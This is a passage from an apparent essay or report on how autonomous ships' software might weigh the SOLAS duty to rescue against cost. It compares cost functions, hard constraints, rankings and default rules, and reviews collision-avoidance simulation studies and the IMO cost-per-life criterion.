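L(a) is the expected number of deaths, E(a) the expected damage to the environment and C(a) the cost in dollars. The software chooses the action with the lowest J. The weights work as exchange rates. If w₃ is 1 and w₁ is 3 million, the ship will spend up to $3 million to prevent one expected death.

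A similar formula appears in early work on self-driving cars. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, imagines a car on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus swerves into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past in case the bus swerves back. For each path X, Goodall multiplies the severity s of every possible outcome x by its probability, and adds the results:

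f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x|X)

He considers the outcomes and their probabilities the hardest part technically, and severity the hardest part morally, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

For the raft, let p be the probability that the alert is real, and value a life at $3 million. Sailing on has an expected cost of p × 1.72 × $3,000,000. Diverting has an expected cost of p × 0.93 × $3,000,000, plus $40,000. The ship therefore diverts when

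p × (1.72 − 0.93) × $3,000,000 > $40,000

which means that p must exceed 40,000/2,370,000, or about 1.7 percent. At a probability of 1 percent, the detour saves 0.0079 of a life on average. The formula values that at $23,700, so the ship sails on. At the threshold itself, the owner pays for about 59 detours for every real raft.

The threshold also depends on how useful the ship would be when it arrived. Suppose the owner fitted no means of getting people aboard, so the ship can do little more than light the scene, and diverting reduces expected deaths only from 1.72 to 1.70. The benefit of answering a real alert is then 0.02 × $3,000,000 = $60,000, and the threshold rises to 67 percent. An owner who saves money on rescue equipment therefore gets a ship that diverts less often, even though the weights are unchanged. A cost function takes the equipment as given, so a flag state that relied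 on one would still have to set a separate minimum for equipment.

A weight that works in one situation may also be too low in another. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) shows this with a simulated robot that learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge over a river, on a small grid. It may push people off the bridge if it collides with them, and others fall into the water by themselves and drown unless the robot reaches them in time.

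Using a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, Dargasz calculated the smallest weight on the moral goals that would guarantee the ethically best behaviour. It was 0.53 when the robot always started from the same place. It rose to 3.56 when she considered every possible position, because the robot might be one step from delivering its package when it had to turn back. Similarly, a shipping company that tuned its weights only on emergencies in mid-ocean might set them too low for a ship that receives a distress call an hour before its berthing slot, when turning back costs the most.

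### Where the $3 million comes from

The figure comes from Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), the IMO's method for judging whether a proposed safety rule is worth its cost. The United Kingdom brought the idea to the IMO in 1993, and the first guidelines followed in 2002, according to IACS's *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026). An assessment has five steps: identify the hazards, analyse the risks, list options for controlling them, compare costs and benefits, and make recommendations.

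The guidelines give an example of ranking hazards on two logarithmic scales, one for severity and one for frequency. Germany and IACS's *Revisions to the FSA Guidelines* (2024) proposed explicit formulas for them. The severity index is 3 + log₁₀ S, where S is the number of deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. The frequency index is 6 + log₁₀ F, where F is the number of accidents per ship per year. Adding the two gives 9 + log₁₀(S × F), so an accident that kills ten people once in 1,000 ship-years (4 + 3 = 7) scores the same as one that kills a single person once in 100 ship-years (3 + 4 = 7). On this scale, ten people who die together count the same as ten who die separately. The raft calculation makes the same assumption when it adds fractions of deaths.

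At the cost-benefit step, analysts calculate the gross cost of averting a fatality (GCAF) and a net version (NCAF). IACS's *Editorial changes to the Revised FSA Guidelines* (2024) sets them out:

GCAF = ΔCost / ΔRisk

NCAF = (ΔCost − ΔEconomic benefit) / ΔRisk

ΔRisk is the number of deaths the measure prevents. Suppose a device for lifting people out of the water costs $1.2 million over a ship's working life and prevents 0.2 deaths. Its GCAF is $6 million. If it also saves the owner $300,000 in other ways, its NCAF is $4.5 million. Germany and IACS recommend looking at the gross figure first, because estimating economic benefits adds uncertainty. They also warn that ranking by cost per fatality favours measures that reduce risk only a little. A $20,000 ladder that prevents 0.02 deaths costs $1 million per life and would rank above the lifting device, even though the device prevents ten times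 as many deaths.

The IMO's criterion was $3 million for many years, and in August 2024 Germany and IACS proposed raising it to $8.7 million, using data from 2019. The increase is less dramatic than it looks, because the guidelines already provide for annual updates, either at a rate of return of about 5 percent or with a formula based on an index of life quality. At 5 percent a year, $3 million grows to $8.7 million in about 22 years. The Maritime Safety Committee agreed on an updated threshold in December 2024, according to DNV's *IMO Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 109)*, and IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee* confirms that it approved revised guidelines, but neither gives the new number. The current figure is therefore probably $8.7 million, but designers should check the guidelines' third revision before using it.

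The full criterion covers injuries and ill health as well as deaths. For accidents that involve only deaths, the guidelines halve it. The choice of figure changes the ship's behaviour considerably:

| Criterion | Value of a life | The ship diverts if the alert is more likely to be real than |
|---|---|---|
| Old, deaths only | $1.5 million | 3.4% |
| Old, deaths and injuries | $3 million | 1.7% |
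| Proposed, deaths only | $4.35 million | 1.2% |
| Proposed, deaths and injuries | $8.7 million | 0.6% |

The higher figure also strengthens the case for rescue equipment. The lifting device, at $6 million per life, fails the old criterion but passes the proposed one. This result depends on whose deaths the analyst counts. If the analyst counted only "persons on board", the phrase in the MASS Code's paragraph on risk, the device would prevent none of the counted deaths on a crewless ship. ΔRisk would be zero, and the device would fail either criterion however little it cost.

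### Ship designs and people in a raft

The IMO developed the criterion for making regulations. Germany and IACS wanted a paragraph in the guidelines to make this clear, because people often mistake FSA for a risk assessment technique. Under the guidelines, analysts should also model a generic ship rather than an individual one. A decision about one ship and one raft is very different from making regulations.

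If the IMO declines to require a $6 million safety measure, nobody can name the people who will die for lack of it. Everyone at sea bears a slightly higher risk, and the money might prevent more deaths elsewhere. But if the ship diverts, each of the four people in the raft is about 20 percentage points more likely to survive. The only reason not to divert is that it would cost the company $40,000, and the company probably won't spend the savings on preventing other deaths. It is hard to see how it could justify not diverting to any of the four.

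A defender of the criterion can reply that these people are just as anonymous when the programmer sets the threshold, because she is writing a policy for thousands of alerts over many years, much as the IMO is. If she ignored cost and the ships answered alerts of which only one in 10,000 was real, the owners would spend $400 million on detours for each real raft, or about $506 million for each life saved. The same money would put the lifting device on more than 400 ships and prevent about 84 deaths.

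This is a good reply about doubtful alerts, and it makes sense to consider cost when choosing cameras or setting an alarm's sensitivity. But it doesn't justify using the criterion once a camera shows four people waving. The formula usually gives the right answer in that case, because the $2.37 million benefit far exceeds the $40,000 cost of diverting. It fails when diverting would help only slightly. Suppose the raft holds one man, and diverting would improve his chance of survival by one percentage point. Whether the ship tries to save him then depends on which edition of the guidelines the programmer used. At $3 million a life, the improvement is worth $30,000, so the ship leaves him, but at $8.7 million it is worth $87,000, so the ship goes.

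### Limits that no action may break

With hard constraints, the software minimises cost only among the actions that stay within certain limits:

minimise C(a), subject to gᵢ(a) ≤ bᵢ for every i

For example, g₁ could be the probability of striking a person, with the limit b₁ set at one in a million. No saving in fuel could then justify a risk of two in a million. Such a limit suits duties not to harm people, and a government inspector can understand it without knowing the cost function.

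The limits can't all be zero. Goodall uses Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to show what happens when a machine follows a rule literally. A car that may never let a human come to harm couldn't brake suddenly to avoid a collision, because its passengers might suffer whiplash. It might not leave the driveway at all. Likewise, a ship with a limit of zero on risk to life would stay in port. With a limit above zero, however, the software ignores any difference between risks that fall below it. Courses with a 0.9-in-a-million and a 0.1-in-a-million chance of striking someone are both acceptable, so the ship takes the cheaper one.

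A more serious problem arises when every action breaks a limit. Suppose a loaded ship must stay at least 150 metres from the reef on each side of a 600-metre channel, and at least 200 metres from anyone in the water. A swimmer is in the middle of the channel, and the ship is too close to stop. The ship can use only a strip 300 metres wide without going too near the reefs, and the swimmer's safety zone covers the strip's full width. For such cases, the software needs another procedure that either ranks the limits or assigns a penalty to each violation.

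Dargasz also writes the robot's task as hard constraints. One function equals 1 if the robot pushes someone into the water, and another equals 1 if someone drowns. If the limit for both is 0, the robot may have no permissible action when a person on the bridge blocks its way to a person in the water. Raising only the drowning limit to 1 removes the conflict by allowing the robot to let someone drown.

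Dargasz doubts that rescue should be a constraint, and the distinction computer scientists draw between safety and liveness properties helps explain why. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as hitting a swimmer. A violation occurs at a definite moment and can't be repaired later. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as picking up a man who is stranded but in no immediate danger. However long the ship has waited, it might still go, so no finite record of its voyage proves a violation, and a filter on its next action can't enforce the duty. If the man will die at a known time, reaching him before then becomes a safety property, but that time is seldom known. Dargasz instead treats rescue as a change of task, in which a delivery robot temporarily stops delivering its package and works on getting the person out.

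Engineers can enforce limits on software that has learned its own behaviour by adding a shield, which removes forbidden actions either before the software chooses or afterwards. Adding the shield only after training can stop the software from completing its task. In one of Dargasz's tests, a delivery robot could cross either of two bridges, but a person who never moved was blocking one of them. The robot was first trained without a shield and learned the shortest route, which crossed the blocked bridge. When Dargasz then switched the shield on, the robot repeatedly tried to enter the same bridge and delivered nothing in 1,000 runs. After training with the shield on, it crossed the other bridge and completed all 1,000 deliveries. A supplier who adds a safety filter to finished navigation software could similarly produce a ship that avoids hitting people but never reaches a life raft that needs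 help.

### Ranking life above everything else

Under a lexicographic ordering, the software compares actions on the most important goal first and considers the next goal only if they tie. If life comes first, the environment second and money third, it compares p × 1.72 expected deaths for sailing on with p × 0.93 for diverting. Diverting is better for any p above zero, so the software ignores its $40,000 cost. A ship with this ordering would divert even when p is one in 10,000, at a cost of $506 million per life saved.

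The result changes slightly if the detour puts anyone at risk, because the ordering puts every life first, including the lives of people who aren't in the raft. Suppose the ship would have to cross a crowded fishing ground, which adds 0.0001 expected deaths whether or not the alert is real. Diverting then saves lives on balance only if 0.79p is more than 0.0001, so p must exceed about 0.013 percent.

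The typical failure comes from very small differences in estimated risk. Software that estimates risk to many decimal places almost never finds an exact tie, so in practice the environment and money would hardly ever count. If one route has 0.000011 expected deaths and damages a reef, while another has 0.000012 and harms nothing, the ship takes the route over the reef, even though no sensor can measure that difference.

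A designer could treat small differences as ties, but this causes a problem of its own. Suppose any difference of up to 0.001 expected deaths counts as a tie between these routes:

| Route | Expected deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $30,000 |
| B | 0.0008 | $20,000 |
| C | 0.0016 | $10,000 |

B ranks above A because they tie on life and B is cheaper, and C ranks above B for the same reason. But A ranks above C because it is safer by more than 0.001, so every route ranks below another and the software cannot settle on one. To avoid this, it can find the safest route, keep all those within 0.001 of it, and choose the cheapest of these, which is B. If fog closed route A, B would become the safest route and the software would choose C, even though nothing about B or C had changed. This is odd, but a designer can probably accept it as long as 0.001 is a defensible figure.

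A weighted cost can produce the same choices as a ranking that puts life first, provided the list of actions is finite. If the actions' costs differ by at most $40,000 and the smallest difference in expected deaths is one in a million, any value of life above $40 billion is enough. Dargasz's calculation of the smallest adequate weight works on this principle. An owner who wrote "$40 billion per life" into a program would have to justify the figure, though.

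Censi, Slutsky, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2019) introduced a more flexible kind of ranking for road vehicles, the rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule scores how badly a path violates it. Designers rank the rules but don't have to rank every pair. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better.

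This suits the treaties' incomplete ranking fairly well. A ship's rulebook could place life above both the environment and property, without ranking those two against each other. If one path then damaged a reef and the other damaged only the ship, the rulebook would not rank either path above the other, and the designers would have to decide what the ship does. They would at least know that the law hadn't settled the choice, which they might never have noticed if they had simply assigned each harm a weight in a weighted sum.

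### Sharing risk on the road and at sea

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023) combined several of these ideas in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*. Their planner estimates the risk that each possible path creates for everyone nearby and applies five principles: minimise the total risk, give priority to whoever would be worst off, treat people equally, take account of who is responsible for the danger, and keep risk within an acceptable maximum. They tested it in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios.

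The principles can conflict. If one path gives a cyclist a 9 percent chance of serious injury and a car passenger a 1 percent chance, and another gives each of them a 6 percent chance, the first has the lower total risk, 10 percent against 12 percent. But the second is more equal and better for the person worst off. The planner needs weights to settle this, so it has the same difficulty as any weighted cost function. It still improved on Goodall's formula, which would add the two people's risks together, by making the distribution of risk visible.

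A ship could use much of this when choosing a path between small boats. Rescue is different because the ship didn't create the danger and can avoid it entirely by sailing away. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a car, but it doesn't help anyone in a raft. A car may also have only a second or two to choose a path, while a ship may have an hour to reach a raft, which is normally long enough to consult someone ashore.

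Responsibility is the principle that transfers worst from road to sea. On the road, there is some case for giving more of the risk to a driver who caused the danger by running a red light. At sea, a planner that gave less weight to people who had set out in an overloaded boat would violate SOLAS, which does not distinguish between people by how they came to be in danger. Treating people equally also gives no guidance about how much property the owner should risk, because a crewless ship has nobody aboard whose risk the software can balance against anyone else's.

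### Duties that defeat other duties

Dargasz uses the philosopher John Horty's framework for reasoning with default rules, which hold unless something more important intervenes. The framework has a set of facts, a set of default rules of the form "if X, then Y", and a ranking of some rules above others. A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions already accepted. It is conflicted if the accepted conclusions contradict its own, and defeated if a higher-ranked triggered rule contradicts it. The software acts on a rule that is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

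Part of the SOLAS duty could look like this:

- Rule 1: if there is information that people are in distress, go to them.
- Rule 2: if the rescue service has requisitioned another ship but not one's own, and that ship is complying, resume the voyage.
- Rule 2 ranks above Rule 1.

Information about a raft triggers only Rule 1, so the ship turns towards the raft. If the rescue service then requisitions another ship, which complies, Rule 2 is triggered and defeats Rule 1, so the first ship may resume its voyage. If the other ship later breaks down, Rule 2 no longer applies and the first ship turns back to the raft. None of these changes requires adjusting a weight. The log can also record which rule the software followed, which is much closer to a reason than a penalty score of 0.83.

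In Horty's simpler version, the ranking is fixed. In another version, reasons can determine the ranking, so a ship could generally put rescue above protecting a reef but reverse the order when it is carrying 100,000 tonnes of oil. Sometimes the ranking doesn't settle a conflict, and two sets of rules are equally acceptable. Dargasz's program then picks one at random to avoid doing nothing. On a ship, it would be better to alert the Master and choose at random only if there were no time to ask.

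*Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) describes James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit agent has moral values built into its construction, like an aircraft alarm that sounds when the ground is too close. An explicit agent recognises morally relevant information and bases its decisions on it. A ship that only keeps 200 metres from every detected object is closer to an implicit agent, while one that follows default rules about distress is closer to an explicit one. The treaties don't require either kind, but a flag state will find it easier to check explicit rules against the text of SOLAS.

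*Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed combining Horty's rules with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the package robot. The rules would generate a shield that blocks morally impermissible actions, and people would correct the rules case by case. Dargasz built and tested such a system. Her robot starts with no moral rules. When it ignores a drowning person, a "moral judge" (in the tests, another program) gives it the rule it should have followed, and the robot ranks this rule above the ones it had acted on. A shield switches on when the robot has a duty to avoid harm, and a separate network trained for rescues takes control when it has a duty to rescue.

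The judge taught the rule-based robot that rescuing a drowning person takes priority over not pushing someone off the bridge. Dargasz compared this robot with one trained on a weighted reward, running each 1,000 times.

| Robot | Runs with someone in the water | Total rescue reward (1 per rescue) | Pushes from the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Weighted reward | 874 | 874 | 0 |

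The weighted robot did better on both counts, partly because it had learned how long a person could stay afloat in this particular simulation, so it could wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. It had also learned where the accident would happen, and went there to wait. The rule-based robot kept delivering its package until someone fell in, and often finished before anyone did, which is why its runs included fewer accidents. Dargasz regards the weighted robot's behaviour as overfitting, meaning that it learned peculiarities of its training that wouldn't hold elsewhere. That seems right about the accident spot, since people don't fall overboard at the same place every time. Waiting for the bridge to clear is harder to dismiss, because a good officer would also wait to avoid running someone down if the short delay wouldn't lead to anyone's death.

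The rule-based robot can't make that judgement, because its rules contain no probabilities. Dargasz ran a version in which a person in the water had a 10 percent chance of drowning at each step, and a collision on the bridge had a 50 percent chance of pushing someone in. In 1,000 runs that all began with the conflict, the robot saved the drowning person 761 times and pushed someone off the bridge in 456 runs. When she raised the chance of drowning to 30 percent per step, rescues fell to 413, while pushes barely changed, at 450. The robot kept rushing across the bridge although it now usually arrived too late. Dargasz accepts that expected outcomes should in principle be able to affect the ranking, but leaves the method for future work.

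A ship's designer would presumably want the opposite ranking, since few people would accept a ship that ran down a swimmer on its way to a raft. Reversing the two rules is easy, but the shield in Dargasz's algorithm is also off while the robot carries out a rescue, so a ship built the same way would stop filtering out dangerous manoeuvres while it was hurrying to help. A maritime version should keep the shield on throughout.

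Correct rules don't guarantee correct behaviour either. The judge expected the robot to save whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network had learned to clear the water as quickly as possible, so the robot started with the nearest person. When Dargasz moved the dangerous spot from the shore to a bridge, the robot still recognised its duty to rescue but often headed for the old place until she trained a new rescue network. Before that, it earned a rescue reward of only 99 in 1,000 runs, although someone was in the water in 396 of them. An autonomous ship could likewise log a correct reason for a manoeuvre and still go to the wrong place.

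### The raft and the treaty duty

Default rules also need a number for the doubtful alert. Rule 1 applies if there is information that people are in distress, so an earlier part of the software must turn a probability into a yes or a no. If an engineer sets that cut-off at 1.7 percent, the rule-based ship treats this alert exactly as a ship using the weighted cost at $3 million a life would. Similarly, if a hard constraint says that sailing on may add no more than 0.001 expected deaths, the ship must divert once p exceeds 0.13 percent.

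| Probability that the alert is real | Expected lives saved by diverting | Value at $3 million a life | Weighted cost | Lexicographic ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.000079 | $237 | Sail on | Divert |
| 1% | 0.0079 | $23,700 | Sail on | Divert |
| 5% | 0.0395 | $118,500 | Divert | Divert |
| 100% | 0.79 | $2,370,000 | Divert | Divert |

For a confirmed raft, both methods agree with the treaties. When a distress signal has only a 0.01 percent chance of being real, the lexicographic ordering requires more than SOLAS does, because such a signal is hardly information that people are in distress. A Master could also reasonably consider the journey unnecessary.

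The 1 percent alert is the hard case. SOLAS gives no probability at which the duty begins, so a lawyer could argue that it hasn't begun. But if it has, the weighted cost is the wrong kind of reason for refusing. The Master would have to write in the log, in effect, that four people's chances were worth $23,700 and the detour cost $40,000. A $40,000 detour isn't an extreme expense for a cargo ship, so it wouldn't justify staying away under the treaties. The later crewed ship isn't an excuse either. Nobody has requisitioned it, and if the raft is real, leaving the rescue to that ship means 0.79 more deaths on average.

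A ship rarely has to choose immediately between ignoring an alert and making the whole detour. Suppose it can slow down for a few minutes while an operator studies the image and calls the rescue coordination centre. This costs $500, settles whether the alert is real, and doesn't reduce anyone's chance of survival. At a probability of 1 percent, the expected cost of checking, and then diverting only if the raft is real, is $500 + 0.01 × $40,000 = $900, while the expected benefit is still $23,700. Even at $3 million a life, checking is worthwhile for any alert with a better chance of being real than about one in 4,700. In practice, checks will sometimes be inconclusive, and their value depends on how many alerts at sea are false.

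A designer could therefore use each method for the part of the duty it fits. Hard constraints should keep the ship from running people down, with a ranked procedure for cases where every action breaks a constraint. Default rules can represent the SOLAS duty and the events that release the ship from it, but a person should decide on any refusal. A cost function can help set the threshold for checking an alert and choose between routes that give the people in the raft the same chance of survival. It should not affect the decision to go to them once their presence is known.

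## Simulation studies: collision avoidance and emergencies

A ship that turns towards a raft must still avoid endangering anyone in its way. Engineers have built this part of the duty into working software and tested much of it in simulation. Their programs follow the main COLREG rules about which ship gives way. How well they protect people, as distinct from ships, depends on a few parameters that the engineers have mostly left unspecified or set to 1.

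### Choosing among 52 manoeuvres

*Ship Collision Avoidance Using Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control* (Johansen, Cristofaro and Perez, 2016) applies model predictive control to encounters between ships. The ship can change course by up to 90 degrees either way in steps of 15, which gives 13 options. It can also keep its speed, slow down, stop or go full astern. The software simulates all 52 combinations with a model of how the ship responds to rudder, engine, wind and current. In the simplest version, it assumes that other vessels hold their course and speed. It selects the manoeuvre with the lowest hazard score and repeats the calculation about every five seconds. Allowing one change of manoeuvre during the prediction would raise the number of combinations to 2,704.

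The hazard score of a manoeuvre is

H = max [C × R + κμ] + f + g

The maximum runs over every nearby vessel, every moment in the prediction and every scenario the engineers include, so the worst case determines that part of the score. C is the penalty for colliding with a vessel, and R is a risk factor. μ is 1 if the manoeuvre would break the head-on or crossing rule and 0 otherwise, and κ is the penalty for breaking it. The term f penalises leaving the planned course and speed, and penalises turns to port more than turns to starboard. The term g penalises manoeuvres that risk running aground.

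With the exponents that Johansen and colleagues typically use, the risk factor is

R = (d_safe / d)⁴ / (t − t₀)

where d is the predicted distance between the hulls, t − t₀ is the time until they are that close, and d_safe is a safe distance that the designer chooses. Beyond d_safe, R is zero. Suppose the safe distance is 200 metres and another vessel will pass 100 metres away in 60 seconds. Then R is 16/60, or about 0.27. If the vessel will pass at 50 metres, R is sixteen times as high. If it will pass at 100 metres in two minutes, R is half as high, because predictions further ahead are less reliable and leave more time to act.

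### Where people could enter the formula

The severity of a collision enters through C:

C = K |v₀ − v|²

Here v₀ and v are the two ships' velocities, so C rises with the square of their relative speed, as the impact energy does. Johansen and colleagues write that K may depend on the other vessel's type and size, and on which ship has to keep clear. They don't mention the people aboard, but K is the obvious place to account for them, and a designer could give a ferry a much larger K than an empty barge.

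Setting K separately for each vessel can change which one the ship steers towards. Suppose a ship making 8 metres per second must pass close to either a drifting fishing boat with six people aboard or an empty barge approaching at 4 metres per second. The squared relative speed is 64 for the boat and 144 for the barge. If K, distance and time are the same for both, the software steers towards the fishing boat. To reverse that choice, K for the boat would have to be more than 2.25 times K for the barge. The ratio could need to be higher still if the distances differ, because passing 20 percent closer to one vessel than to the other makes R about 2.4 times as large for the closer vessel.

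Squared speed is also a poor measure of harm to a person. A large ship will probably kill a swimmer it strikes at either 4 or 8 metres per second, but the formula treats the slower collision as only a quarter as severe. If the hulls touch, d is zero and R has no finite value, so the engineer must also set a minimum distance so that the software can compare collisions.

A designer could let K depend on right of way, so that hitting a vessel that should have given way carries a smaller penalty. There is some case for this if the vessel's skipper is alone. But a ferry's passengers didn't steer it, and they would bear most of the added risk.

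Using "max" in the formula is also an ethical choice. Because only the worst encounter counts, a manoeuvre that passes dangerously close to five boats scores no worse than one that passes equally close to a single boat. This resembles the principle of protecting whoever is worst off, one of the five that Geisslinger and colleagues built into their planner for cars. Adding up the encounters instead would make the first manoeuvre's penalty about five times as large. An engineer might choose between the two methods for mathematical convenience without noticing that the choice affects who is put at risk.

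Johansen and colleagues do recognise that tuning involves ethical and legal considerations beyond COLREG, but place these outside the scope of their paper.

### What the early simulations tested

The 2016 paper has three simulated cases. In the first, another ship approaches head-on, and the autonomous ship turns to starboard and later returns to its path. The second adds a ship crossing from starboard, and the autonomous ship makes a larger turn. In the third, both other ships change course unpredictably, so the engineers increase the safe distance and the autonomous ship keeps further away.

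A longer paper on the same method, *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, by Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, simulates up to eight vessels that change course and speed at random. Its charts and graphs of individual runs show that the method can find sensible routes through heavy traffic, but it doesn't report a collision rate over hundreds of runs, so readers can't tell how often the method fails.

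In one of these cases, several vessels crossed from starboard, so the autonomous ship should have kept out of their way. Instead, it turned to port and passed ahead of most of them. The software recorded no breach because the vessels stayed beyond the distance at which the designers had set the crossing rule to apply. Their choice of distance therefore affects how often the ship has to give way.

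In the other case, vessels crossing from port failed to give way as they should have. The ship found a safe path, but Johansen and colleagues judged that it wasn't very robust. They then made the software allow for possible radar errors of 1 metre per second in each vessel's speed and 3 degrees in its direction. With those errors included, the ship stopped and waited for the others to pass, which was safer for the people aboard them and closer to what a careful officer would do.

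Tengesdal (2020), in *On collision risk assessment for autonomous ships using scenario based mpc*, took this further by estimating the probability of a collision. The software draws many random variations of another vessel's position and velocity and calculates how often they lead to a collision. A filter reduces the random error from using a limited number of draws. A probability is more useful than a safe distance for ethical purposes because a designer can multiply it by the number of people who would be hurt, though somebody still has to supply that number.

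### The branching-course algorithm

To avoid a collision, a ship usually turns, holds the new course for a while and turns back. Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues (2019) designed the software in *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* to plan three manoeuvres in succession over 55 seconds. It combines each of five speeds with each of five courses at the first step and tries three courses at each of the next two, so it compares up to 225 paths. It carries out the first manoeuvre of the best path and plans again every five seconds.

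The cost of a path is

G = w₁ × (deviation from the planned path) + w₂ × (closeness to other vessels) + w₃ × (change of plan)

The last term discourages the vessel from changing its plan with every small change in the radar data, which would also make its movements hard for others to predict. The weights are 1 for deviation, 6,000 for closeness and 4,200 for changes of plan. Deviation is measured in metres multiplied by seconds, with a further penalty for pointing in the wrong direction. Closeness is measured in seconds spent near another vessel, with the highest penalty in a "collision region" that extends 50 metres ahead of that vessel. One second there adds at least 6,000 to the total penalty, as much as sailing 200 metres to the side of the planned path for 30 seconds.

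Unlike the 2016 formula, this one adds up the closeness penalties for all nearby vessels. It also gives each vessel i a weight wᵢ, which Eriksen and colleagues suggest could reflect the vessel's type, size or speed "in severe situations". For simplicity, they set every weight to 1, so a canoe counts as much as a passenger ferry, and so does a buoy if the radar tracks it. Equal weights are a defensible start, because radar can't count people and AIS messages ordinarily don't report how many are aboard. But a designer who wanted to protect the ferry's passengers could simply raise the ferry's weight.

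Eriksen and colleagues tested the software at sea instead of in simulation, using an 8.45-metre boat on the Trondheimsfjord in October 2017. The other vessel, a converted 12-metre lifeboat, held a steady course at about 5 knots, even when COLREG required it to turn.

| Encounter | Position data | What the autonomous boat did | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | AIS | Turned to port, contrary to the head-on rule | 197.8 m |
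| Head-on | Radar | Turned to starboard | 100.8 m |
| Head-on, with two unexpected vessels nearby | Radar | Turned to starboard | 132.5 m |
| Crossing from starboard | Radar | Passed ahead | 214.0 m |
| Crossing from starboard | Radar | Passed behind | 106.2 m |
| Overtaking | Radar | Passed on the lifeboat's port side | 127.3 m |
| Crossing from port; lifeboat failed to give way | Radar | Turned to starboard and slowed | 231.7 m |

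The boat avoided a collision every time, although the radar's estimate of the lifeboat's course was sometimes off by as much as 40 degrees. One of the unexpected vessels was a fast leisure craft without AIS, so only the radar could detect it. When the boat departed from the usual rule or preference, it kept a larger distance. Eriksen and colleagues therefore call the algorithm "COLREGs-aware" and complain that others claim compliance for software that follows only part of the regulations.

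Seven runs with one cooperative target are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they exposed two limitations. In the overtaking run, the software treated a fixed navigation mark as a moving vessel. In the last run, the boat slowed to the lifeboat's speed and travelled alongside it, because passing ahead would have taken longer than the 55 seconds the software could plan ahead.

Eriksen and colleagues proposed adding a planner that looks further ahead, and *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) describes this combination. Its simulations include a vessel that ignores COLREGs and a case where two vessels suddenly manoeuvre dangerously close by and the software switches to an emergency state.

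### Writing COLREG in temporal logic

In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) wrote COLREG's collision rules in temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true and when, instead of relying on penalties for breaking the rules. Temporal logic adds three operators to ordinary logic. G means that something holds at every future moment, F that it holds at least once, and U that one thing holds until another does. Numbers after an operator limit it to a time interval.

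With the values they chose, the duty to give way in a crossing becomes roughly:

G (a crossing lasts 60 s → F[0, 130 s] (the ship turns to starboard) and F[60, 200 s] (it is no longer on a collision course))

Whenever the ship has to give way and the situation persists for a minute, it must make a clear turn to starboard within 130 seconds and be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds. A clear turn is at least 20 degrees, so that the other ship can recognise it. The software looks seven minutes ahead for a collision course, which in effect sets COLREG's "in ample time" at seven minutes. The head-on and overtaking rules have the same form. Under the stand-on rule, the ship must not turn until it stops being the stand-on vessel.

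The rules are also ranked, in a rulebook of the kind Censi and colleagues proposed for cars. The emergency rule comes first, the three give-way rules rank equally after it, and the stand-on rule comes last. To detect an emergency, the software calculates every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes. A ship travelling at 5 metres per second could end up as far as 730 metres to either side of its straight-line track. The emergency rule applies if holding course could bring the autonomous ship into contact with any of those positions.

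Krasowski and Althoff use a shield to enforce the rules on a reinforcement-learning agent, filtering out unlawful actions before the agent chooses. They prove that every remaining action is lawful under their formulas. The proof assumes two power-driven vessels on the open sea, no fixed obstacles, no other rule already in force, and perfect knowledge of the other ship's position and speed.

The proof also doesn't cover the purpose of the emergency rule, which is to minimise the risk of a collision. COLREG doesn't define what that means, so Krasowski and Althoff say they can't specify it formally or verify it. They designed three manoeuvres instead. The ship turns 90 degrees if the other vessel is ahead and coming towards it, speeds up if the other vessel is almost astern and speeding up is certain to be enough, and otherwise steers to pass behind the other vessel's stern. These responses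 are sensible, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they prevent a collision.

### What the learning agent achieved

Krasowski and Althoff generated 2,000 dangerous encounters and kept 30 percent of them for testing. They trained three kinds of agent, ten of each. The first had only a penalty for collisions, the second also had a reward for obeying COLREG, and the third had the lawful-action filter throughout training.

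| Agent | Reached its destination | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty only | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Reward for obeying COLREG | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Collision penalty only, filter added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Reward for obeying COLREG, filter added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Filter during and after training | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

Rewarding good behaviour hardly reduced collisions, but the filter eliminated them. As in Dargasz's tests with the package robot, adding the filter only after training left the agents unable to finish many journeys. Complying with the rules also took time, as the agent trained with the filter needed 647 seconds on average, compared with 544 for the one that had only a reward for compliance.

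If each of the ten agents faced each of the 600 test encounters once, there were no collisions in 6,000 runs, where the reward alone would have led to about 170. That is strong evidence within the simulator, but the evidence from real traffic is much weaker. Krasowski and Althoff took 49 encounters from ship tracks recorded off the US coast in January 2019 and replaced one vessel in each with their agent. The agents without the filter collided in 0.41 percent of runs, which works out at two in 490, and those with it had no collisions. Zero collisions in 490 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 0.6 percent, so this test can't establish that the filter made a difference. The other ship also follows its recorded track, so it never reacts to the agent.

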